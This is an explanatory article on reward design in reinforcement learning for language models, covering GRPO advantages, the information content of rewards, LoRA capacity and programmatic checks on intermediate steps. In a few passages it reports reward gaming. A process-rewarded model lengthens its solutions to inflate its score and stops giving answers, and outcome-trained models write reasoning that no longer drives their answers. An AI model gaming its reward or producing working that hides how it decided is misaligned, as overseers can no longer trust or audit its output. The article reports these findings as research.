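# Richer feedback for training language models: checks on tokens, steps and constraints

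## How a model learns from the score of an episode

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one. Pretraining on a very large body of text first sets these probabilities, and later stages of training adjust them so that the model follows instructions, solves problems or operates software. In one of these later stages, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the most common version, the score is one number for the whole attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Richer feedback is anything that gives the update more information than that one number, such as partial scores, scores for intermediate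 steps, error messages, or a second model's probabilities for every token.

### Episodes, verifiers and rewards

The vocabulary comes from older work on reinforcement learning, and Wolfe's overview of the field applies it to language models. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or, for a model that uses tools, to its last action. Episodes can be very long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the solution to a grade-school word problem at about 500 tokens and that to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Episodes for agents, which alternate between writing and acting on a website or a code repository, routinely exceed 100,000 tokens.

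A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output, or part of one, is correct. For a maths problem, it can extract the final answer and compare it with the known one; for a programming task, it can run the code against test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks. In the established method, people compared pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, was trained to predict their preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training used about 30,000 prompts, partly maths problems and partly instructions with constraints that a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, and from 42.0% to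 43.7% on the harder MATH.

The Tulu reward is an outcome reward, meaning it depends only on the final result. A process reward depends on intermediate steps, such as a line of a derivation or a tool call. Outcome rewards are more common because final answers are easy to check. But an episode of thousands of tokens then receives only a yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information.

### Imitation and reinforcement

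Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before reinforcement learning, has no such shortage. Trainers collect demonstrations, meaning prompts paired with good responses, and adjust the network to make each response more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Every position adds a term, and each term compares the model's probabilities with the token that the demonstrator in fact wrote. Training of this kind tends to be uneventful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning on one to eight GPUs, records a run in which 313 steps took the loss from 1.286 to 0.307 and the share of correctly predicted tokens from 75.4% to 93.3%.

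Imitation also has limits. The same book describes a model fine-tuned on thousands of search sessions by experts, who searched again whenever the first results were inadequate. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what a search session looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile. Someone also has to produce the demonstrations, and a model that copies them perfectly only matches the skill of whoever wrote them.

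Reinforcement learning does without demonstrations and trains on the model's own text. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. The obstacle is that $R$ comes out of something like a test suite, and no gradient passes through a test suite. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way round it. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the expectation is itself an expectation:

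$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling answers and scoring them. The estimate is a sum with one term for each sampled token. Each term contains the direction in weight space that makes that token more likely, and the reward sets how far the update goes in that direction.

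With rewards of 0 and 1, this raw formula raises the probability of tokens sampled in successful episodes, while failed episodes have no effect. Practical methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward and multiply by the difference, which is called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled tokens and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to its size. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the tokens the policy chose.

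*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, expresses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same form, as a sum over tokens of each token's log-probability gradient times a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every token, and in reinforcement learning it comes from the reward. Both methods therefore train on every token, so calling outcome rewards "sparse", as people often do, can mislead. But a demonstration supplies the right token at each position, whereas a reward only raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model happened to sample, by an amount that does not depend on position.

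### Scoring an answer against its group

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, now one of the most widely used policy-gradient methods for language models. Its baseline costs almost nothing to compute. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

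Suppose that a prompt asks for a Python function, `median(xs)`. It should return the middle value of a list of numbers, the average of the two middle values if the length is even, and `None` if the list is empty. The verifier runs four tests and returns 1 only if the function passes them all. The policy writes four answers, of which only one passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.433. The passing answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. GRPO copies 1.73 to every token of the passing answer, comments and variable names included, and −0.58 to every token of each failing one. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance gives 1.5 and −0.5. The proportions are the same.)

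The update takes a step along the weighted sum. To keep any single batch from badly damaging the policy, most implementations stop pushing a token's probability once it has moved about 20% from its value at sampling. The new policy then generates new answers, and the cycle repeats. Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects, such as larger advantages in groups where nearly all answers get the same score.

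Giving every token the same score is imprecise, but it is not wrong on average. A harmless line appears in both passing and failing answers, so over many episodes the changes to its probability roughly cancel, while a line that breaks the function keeps appearing in failing answers. This averaging takes many samples, however, and the errors are obvious within a single group. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, point out that when a solution has a sound set-up but a slip in its last step, the good steps lose probability along with the bad one. The problem is worse for agents. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at the third turn causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. Working out which tokens or steps caused a result is called credit assignment. Models can still improve a fair amount without it. With scores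 from a learned reward model, GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter maths model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group gives no update, whether all its answers passed or all failed. The mean equals each reward, so every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) This matters more when all the answers fail, because those groups come from problems the model has yet to learn. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty has about a two-in-three chance of failing eight attempts in a row, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$.

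*What Broke & Why* describes a run on a task beyond the model's reach, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The search agent in the same book also stalled at first, because all its queries were malformed and failed alike. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples made some attempts succeed. A model can still learn when a high share of its groups contain only attempts with the same score. A 32-billion-parameter model training on competition maths showed zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps, and its trainers nearly shut it down before they saw that it was learning steadily from the rest.

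The other common baseline is a critic, a second network that uses the text so far to predict the remaining reward at every token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the Tulu team used, trains a critic alongside the policy and subtracts its predictions from the episode's reward, so the advantage can differ from token to token even when the only reward comes at the end. DeepSeek dropped the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy, and because it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

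### Three ways to enrich the feedback

Before the verifier returns 0 for a broken `median`, it runs four tests, records which of them failed and catches any error messages, but the reward includes none of this information. Feedback can be richer in three ways: it can take more possible values, attach to more places in the episode, and contain more than a score.

Suppose that the four tests are `[1, 2, 9]` and `[9, 1, 2]`, which should both give 2, then `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, which should give 2.5, and the empty list. Early in training, a group of four answers might look like this:

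| Answer | What the code does | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Fraction passed | Advantage from the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list, returns the element at the middle position | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| B | Returns the element at the middle position without sorting | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | Returns the average of all the numbers | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
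| D | Does not run, because of a syntax error | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

A reward with more possible values can give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines a verifiable reward as a score from 0 to some maximum K, with pass or fail as the smallest case. Under the all-or-nothing reward, these answers form an all-fail group and give no update. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the update makes A more likely and D less likely. *What Broke & Why* recommends graded rewards as the first remedy for unanimous groups, but warns that a reward with a range offers more ways to game it. The example also shows two problems with partial credit. Answer C rests on the wrong idea and passes a test only because the mean and the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 coincide, yet it scores the same as B. And the 1.41 for A applies to all of its tokens, so the update also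 makes the faulty line that returns the middle element more likely.

Attaching feedback to more places in an answer lets training reward the good parts and penalize the bad ones. Answer A has a good line, `s = sorted(xs)`, and a bad one, `return s[len(s) // 2]`. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, outcome-only GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, $A_i$, while a dense reward gives each token $A_i + w_{i,t}$, where $w_{i,t}$ varies within the answer. They estimate $w_{i,t}$ by cutting an answer at several points, sampling continuations from each cut and counting how many reach a correct result. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed from the prompt alone, 40% after the sorting line and none after the faulty return. The sorting line then earns +0.2 and the return line −0.4. If every answer in a group fails, $A_i$ is zero, but $w_{i,t}$ can still be nonzero. Feedback can be attached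 to single tokens, lines, steps of an argument or whole turns of an agent. The estimates need to be right, because a wrong $w_{i,t}$ affects training as strongly as a correct one.

Feedback with richer content identifies the fault, for example by naming the failed test or reporting that `median([])` raised an index error on the second line. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place such text between a bare score and a full demonstration. It can locate an error, name a violated constraint or suggest a repair, and it takes less work to produce than a full solution. However, a policy gradient multiplies each token's gradient by a number, so it cannot use text directly. Showing the model the feedback and rewarding a second attempt does not solve this problem. When Song and colleagues tried it, second attempts improved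 but first attempts hardly did, and first attempts are the ones that matter when no feedback is available.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model itself to convert the text feedback into numbers. They add the feedback to the prompt, have the model recompute the probability of each token in its original answer, and use the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one as that token's advantage. In their example, a model had written a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that the list should not include n. The recomputed probabilities differed from the original ones at only a few tokens.

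A stronger model can serve as the teacher in the same way, with or without a message. Its probabilities provide information about where to change the answer as well as what to write instead, because they cover every token the policy could have written at each position. On answer A, a competent teacher would give `return` a low probability right after the sorting line and a higher probability to an `if` that handles the empty list.

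## How much information a reward carries

Information theory provides a way to compare these kinds of feedback before anyone builds them. Its unit, the bit, is the information in one fair coin toss. An event with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits when it happens, so less likely events carry more information. A signal's entropy is the average number of bits it carries. No training method can, on average, extract more information from a signal than its entropy.

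### Pass or fail

Suppose that a policy solves a given problem with probability $p$. A pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail carries $-\log_2(1-p)$, so the average episode carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is one bit, at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 5%, a pass carries 4.32 bits, but 19 episodes in 20 end in a fail that carries 0.07, and the average is 0.29. A problem that the policy always solves, or never solves, carries nothing.

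A demonstration gives the model a correct answer on every example, however unlikely the model was to find one. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025), which works through the proofs, calculates that a demonstration carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information under some simplifying assumptions, where $p$ is again the chance that the model would have succeeded on its own.

| Pass rate | Pass-or-fail reward, $H(p)$ | Demonstration, $-\log_2 p$ |
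|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 9.97 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.64 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 4.32 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.152 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.014 |

A reward carries more information than a demonstration when the pass rate is above 50%, but a model that starts from nothing spends little of its training there. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computation, as the power laws of pretraining suggest, then going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much as going from one in ten to near certainty. For a one-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000, a model guessing at random would get 16.6 bits from seeing the right token and about 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess was right. Reinforcement learning on language models works because pretraining has already brought the pass rate into a useful range.

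A guessing game shows how much the pass rate matters. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000. If the only replies are "right" and "wrong", the other player needs about 500 guesses on average, and the first reply carries 0.011 bits. If the replies are "higher" and "lower", ten guesses are enough. Both games have essentially two possible replies, but in the second a good player chooses guesses that make them equally likely. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, another blog post, tested models on a similar task, memorising a random number. Across 60 training runs, it found the predicted gap between learning from the number itself and learning from verdicts.

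The table leaves out the effort of obtaining demonstrations. Trainers sometimes obtain them by sampling the model and keeping only the successes. At a pass rate of 5%, they need an average of 20 episodes to find one success, which carries 4.32 bits, or 0.216 bits per episode. That is less than the 0.286 bits per episode in the reward, because this method discards the failures.

The one-bit limit can look implausible, since the gradient for a model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion entries. *sft v rl* explains why the length does not help. Let $S$ be the unknown correct answer, $\tau$ the text the policy wrote, $r$ the reward and $g$ the update. Write $I(a;b)$ for the mutual information of $a$ and $b$, the number of bits that knowledge of one gives about the other. Then

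$$I(g;S) \le I((\tau,r);S) = I(r;S \mid \tau) \le H(r \mid \tau) \le 1.$$

The first inequality holds because the trainer computes $g$ from $\tau$ and $r$, and computation cannot add information about $S$. The equality holds because the policy generated $\tau$ without access to $S$, so the text alone carries no information about $S$. The remaining term is the entropy of a yes-or-no reward. Anyone with the weights and the text could compute all 8 billion entries of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ before the verifier ran, so the verifier supplies only the number that multiplies them.

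Sampling a group of answers can raise the limit, but by less than one bit for each extra attempt if the problem has a single correct answer. Attempts with the same final answer then get the same verdict, and at most one of the distinct answers can be correct. *sft v rl* shows that the limit in this case is $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, where $M$ is the number of distinct final answers in the group. Eight attempts carry at most 3.17 bits if their answers all differ, and at most one bit if their answers are all the same.

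### The bits in a whole training run

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an essay by John Schulman and others at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, applies this arithmetic to a whole training run. The essay is about LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to each weight matrix $W$. The rank, the inner dimension that $B$ and $A$ share, sets how many numbers are trained.

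The company's researchers trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the verdicts carry at most 320,000 bits. Even the smallest possible adapter, with a rank of 1, has about 3 million parameters on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Experiments on synthetic data had found that neural networks can store two bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could store all the verdicts nearly 19 times over. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) suggests that two bits is low. It tested models on random text, which has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter.

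If outcome rewards carry so little information, a tiny adapter should learn from them as well as a full set of weights does. In the experiments, rank-1 adapters did reach the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on both GSM8K and MATH. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and smaller adapters fell behind sooner. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a widely used training library, now repeats the one-bit estimate as a reason to choose small adapters for reinforcement learning.

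The same count applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with outcome rewards. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million episodes. The verdicts on all these episodes would fit in a file smaller than a megabyte.

Both totals are high because they assume a pass rate of 50% on every problem and no overlap between attempts. Under the limit from *sft v rl*, 32 attempts at a problem with one correct answer carry at most $\log_2 33$, or 5.04 bits, and the total for 10,000 problems drops from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

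In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), philosopher Toby Ord counts bits per token instead of per episode. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Most tokens give less information to a model that already predicts text well, so Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of the process. DeepSeek's early reasoning models used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition problem, so outcome rewards provided less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents on tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an episode uses a million tokens, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens.

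Ord checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4. He assumes the model has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which occupy $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens of text, which gives 3 bits of weights per token. But this counts the memory each weight occupies, about 30 bits. Experiments have found that models retain 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so GPT-4 could have retained only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. The correction reduces a gap of 30,000 or more by about a factor of ten.

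These limits apply to the reward, but an episode also contains other information. An agent that opens a web page or reads an error message receives thousands of tokens of new text, which a policy gradient does not train the model to predict. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model trained to predict its observations might learn far more from each episode, and that the one-bit claim may hold only for policy gradients.

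### Eight tests

Ord says the obvious way to get more than one bit from an episode is to give partial credit. He adds that a reward stored as a 32-bit number can in theory carry at most 32 bits, but that a model may get only a few useful bits from it.

Suppose a verifier runs eight tests on a program, and each test passes half the time, independently of the others. All eight pass with probability 1/256, so an all-or-nothing reward carries $H(1/256)$, or 0.037 bits. A count of the passed tests has nine possible values, but four passes are 70 times as common as eight, and the entropy is 2.54 bits. The full list of results has 256 equally likely values and carries 8 bits.

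Now suppose each test still passes half the time, but every program passes either all the tests or none. The count is then always 0 or 8, and all the entries in the list are the same.

| Signal | Bits if the tests are independent | Bits if the tests always agree |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0.037 | 1 |
| Number of tests passed | 2.54 | 1 |
| Full list of results | 8 | 1 |

Adding tests therefore does not always add information. Most real test suites lie between the two columns. In the earlier `median` example, a function with a syntax error fails all four tests, and one that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes both tests that use an odd number of values. Partial credit adds the most information when full success is rare and the tests fail for different reasons.

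A trainer can estimate these numbers before building a reward by sampling perhaps 32 episodes per prompt from the current policy, running every check and tabulating the results. The trainer should compute the entropy for each prompt separately and then average the results. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the pooled pass rate of 50% gives an entropy of one bit per episode, but the true figure is zero. For a list of results, the sum of the individual tests' entropies is an upper bound, which is too high if the tests overlap. An estimate from the frequencies of whole patterns of results tends to be too low, because 32 episodes can show at most 32 patterns, or 5 bits. The true value usually lies between the two.

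### From the signal to the update

A signal can have high entropy without being useful. A reward from a random number generator can have 32 bits of entropy and carry no information about the task. The more relevant quantity is the mutual information between the signal and the goal, which is the signal's entropy minus the entropy it would still have if the goal were known. Suppose a problem has a pass rate of 50% and a verifier gives the wrong verdict, at random, 10% of the time. Its verdicts still have one bit of entropy, but they carry only $1 - H(0.1)$, or 0.53 bits, of information about whether the answer is correct, so the errors remove nearly half of the information.

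The list of eight independent results also looks less impressive from this angle. Whether a program passes every test has an entropy of 0.037 bits, so at most 0.037 of the list's 8 bits can bear on it. The other 7.96 bits describe how a program falls short. They are useful if programs that pass more tests are steps toward a complete solution, but of little use if the passes are accidents, like that of the `median` function that returned the average of all the numbers.

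Training can also lose information between the signal and the update. If a trainer adds up the eight results and computes one advantage from the sum, the 8 bits shrink to 2.54. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, summarises an essay in which Yingru Li treats this as a structural bottleneck. When one advantage multiplies the gradient of the whole episode, the update can carry at most $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of the number of separate rewards or the size of the model. Lu describes $B$ as the batch size, while Thinking Machines Lab derives the same expression with $B$ as the number of distinct values the advantage can take. The second definition fits the argument better because the limit comes from the entropy of that one multiplier. If each step has its own advantage, the limit rises to the entropy of the whole sequence of rewards. In the extreme case, described in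 *sft v rl*, yes-or-no checks on $T$ tokens can carry up to $T$ bits in total.

Even this limit can overstate how useful a signal is. Suppose the trainer weights the eight test results by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 before adding them up. Every pattern of results then has its own total between 0 and 255, so the single number preserves all 8 bits. The policy gradient cannot use them, because the calculation does not connect the third test's share of the total with the lines that test exercises. The weights would also make one test count 128 times as much as another for no reason. To benefit from the full list of results, the update has to apply different results to different parts of the answer, which is the credit assignment problem again.

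GRPO also discards the information in a group where every attempt fails. At a pass rate of 5%, eight failures in a row carry 8 × 0.074, or about 0.59 bits, which is mild evidence that the policy's usual approach is wrong.

### Whether more bits mean more learning

Reinforcement learning on outcomes can take a language model from occasional to reliable success in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and clear gains sometimes appear within ten. This is much faster than one would expect from the figures above. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful episodes provides a target at every token, yet it tends to work less well than a policy gradient.

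One explanation is that the few bits in an outcome reward are all about the task, while most of the bits in a demonstration are about its wording. Two correct solutions to a math problem can differ in nearly every word. Supervised training pushes the model to reproduce the wording of the one it sees, and the part of the gradient that concerns the mathematics may be small compared with the part that concerns phrasing. Ord concedes a version of this point when he observes that some of the bits in pretraining encode the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards.

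In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that when every answer has a reward, features that do not affect success, such as a harmless line of code, cancel out over many samples. A demonstration has no reward, so on their account the model cannot tell which of the demonstration's features matter and has to absorb all of them.

Few bits are enough only if the model needs to change very little. Game-playing agents that learned from scratch by reinforcement learning needed enormous amounts of play, because they had to learn everything from the reward. A language model trained on maths problems has already learned the language and most of the mathematics. Ord suspects that, because the reward carries so few bits, models improve greatly on the tasks in their training but little on others.

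The objection implies that richer feedback helps only if the extra bits are about the task. A judge's score for each step may partly reflect style, and a teacher's probabilities for each token certainly reflect the teacher's preferred phrasing.

Morris and colleagues tested their hypothesis by making the trainable part of the model absurdly small. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

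$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the few directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, and the $P_i$ are small random matrices. Training keeps all of these frozen and adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many layers can share the same $v_i$, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

Training just 13 parameters with GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed at least a million parameters to work at its best. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the two methods also used different training text, since the supervised models learned from other people's text and the GRPO models from their own. The paper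 acknowledges that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

The size of the adapter also directly limits how much the model could retain from training, since 13 parameters at 16 bits each hold only 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, repeated three times. That makes 90,000 episodes, each with a reward carrying at most one bit. The model therefore gained 15 percentage points while keeping less than one bit for every 400 episodes. The supply of bits did not limit learning on this task, and it is hard to see what a denser signal could have added, except perhaps speed.

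It is less clear how far that conclusion extends. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a style, such as writing longer solutions. Their second set of experiments, which used a baseline from another project's set-up, supports this. The same untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K there instead of 76%, so part of the 15 points may come from the format of the answers. Qwen models may also have been pretrained on similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance.

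Tiny updates achieved a smaller share of the improvement from full fine-tuning when that improvement was larger. Full fine-tuning raised the general-purpose Qwen model's average score on six maths benchmarks by 14.9 points, and training just 196 parameters achieved 87% of that gain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, full fine-tuning added 22.3 points. Training 196 parameters achieved only 29% of that gain, while training about 100,000 achieved 80%. All of the tests were in mathematics.

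*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a student project at Stanford, directly compared rewards of different density by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with the same GRPO program and three rewards. The outcome reward was based on whether the final answer was correct. The process reward came from a learned judge that scored each line of the solution without seeing the correct answer. The distillation reward compared the model's probability for each token with that of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. If a denser reward gives the model more information, training with it should require a larger adapter, so Gernitis tested each reward with five adapter ranks from 1 to 256 and with full fine-tuning.

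| Reward | Number of scores | Accuracy with a rank-1 adapter | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One per episode | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Process | One per line | 46.7% at its peak, then near 0% | 48.3% at its peak, then near 0% |
| Distillation | One per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5%. Rank made no visible difference under any of the rewards, and Gernitis concludes that the capacity hypothesis is false, but the experiment is too small to establish that. Each setting had three runs of 100 steps, with 16 episodes per step, and the test set had 100 problems, so differences of about five points are within the noise.

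The adapters were also so large that the experiment could hardly have revealed a shortage of capacity. A rank-1 adapter for this model, the smallest used, has roughly a million parameters, enough to store about two million bits. Each run produced 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens. Even at one bit per token, distillation would have supplied little more information than the smallest adapter can hold.

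The reward with the fewest bits produced the best model, and the one with the most bits produced the smallest gain. The short training and the cap on output length may be part of the reason. The teacher's own solutions averaged 3,211 tokens, twice what the student could write, so the student was learning to imitate solutions it had no room to finish. Gernitis also points to the training target, because distillation rewards resemblance to the teacher and improves accuracy only as a by-product.

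The process reward failed in all 18 of its runs. The advantage at each point was the sum of the scores of all the remaining lines, so the model could increase its advantage by writing more lines. Accuracy rose for the first 20 to 40 training steps. Then the solutions grew until they hit the length cap, and the model stopped giving final answers.

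## Writing programs that check intermediate steps

The process reward in Gernitis's experiment relied on a learned judge's estimates, but a program can check some steps without estimating. It can multiply 12 by 4, look up whether a chess move captures a piece, or run one line of a formal proof. Rewards based on these checks extend RLVR from the end of an episode to its intermediate steps.

### What an outcome reward leaves unchecked

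Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If good working produces right answers, training on final answers should improve the working too. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with two measurements in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the working. The researchers cut the working off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. The score is

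$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score near zero means that the model would have given the same answer without the working.

Sufficiency measures whether the working makes sense to someone else. The researchers delete the answer from the working and ask a second model to recover it, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The measure is rough because a solution that uses numbers from the question without restating them can score 0 even if every step is clear.

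Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of generated puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In one puzzle, the model had to apply a list of operations, such as mirroring and cropping, to a grid of numbers. Its accuracy improved while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

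The model had apparently learned to solve many of these puzzles without the working. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training but told the model to answer immediately. The models that answered immediately finished about 5 points ahead on average on puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, but 18 points behind on the rest.

Poor working matters to anyone who reads it to audit an answer or find a mistake, and it can also hold accuracy back. On eight of the low-scoring puzzles, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on up to 512 worked explanations from a stronger model. Accuracy after reinforcement learning reached 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without the explanations. Adding the two scores to the reward also improved the working but did not change accuracy, probably because the scores, unlike the explanations, contained no information about how to solve the puzzles.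 Checks on intermediate steps do contain such information, because they depend on what is true at each point in the solution.

### From free text to checkable claims

Suppose that a model has to work out the price of four tickets at £12 each with a booking fee of £5. A reward for its intermediate steps takes five pieces of work:

1. Choose statements whose truth a program can decide. In a word problem, these could be the individual calculations.
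2. Teach the model to write them in a fixed form, such as `12 * 4 = 48`, by supervised fine-tuning on examples.
3. Extract the statements with fixed rules. A simple text pattern can find every calculation in this form, whereas free prose would need another model to interpret it.
4. Check each statement by computing it, applying a rule or comparing it with a stored reference.
5. Combine the results and add them to the outcome reward.

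The fine-tuning examples mainly teach the model to put each claim where a program can find it. They don't have to make the model good at the task, because reinforcement learning can then make the claims more accurate.

### Chess as a test case

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call their version of this procedure verifiable process supervision (VPS) and develop it mainly on chess. The model reads a position and a list of legal moves, 27 on average, and has to find the best move. Chess suits this because a program can answer some questions about a move from the rules, and most of the others reliably with Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

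To teach the format, the researchers took 10,000 positions that Stockfish had already analysed and turned each analysis into a written trace. Each trace covers Stockfish's three best moves. For each move, it lists any capture, check or forced mate, the likely continuation, the size of the advantage in pawns and the probability of winning. The trace ends with the move that has the highest probability of winning. After fine-tuning on these traces, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, found the best move in only 21.2% of test positions.

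Reinforcement learning on 50,000 puzzles followed. Text patterns pulled the claims out of each trace, and seven checks scored them from 0 to 1.

| Claim | Reference | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | Engine | Full within 0.1 percentage points, falling to zero at 10 |
| Advantage in pawns | Engine | Full within 0.1 pawns, falling to zero at 3; zero for naming the wrong side |
| Continuation | Engine | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for successive correct moves |
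| Capture | Rules of chess | All or nothing, for the right piece and square |
| Check | Rules of chess | All or nothing |
| Forced mate | Engine | Partial credit for nearly the right number of moves |
| Final choice | The trace itself | All or nothing, for choosing the move with the highest stated probability |

A missing claim earns zero. For the two numerical claims, the credit depends on the error $d$:

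$$r(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le \delta \\ 1 - \dfrac{d-\delta}{\Delta-\delta} & \delta < d \le \Delta \\ 0 & d > \Delta. \end{cases}$$

If the engine puts the probability of winning at 87% and the model writes 84%, then $d = 3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$, and the claim's reward is 1 − 2.9/9.9, or about 0.71. Differences of up to $\delta$ get full credit so that minor fluctuations in the engine's output don't affect the reward.

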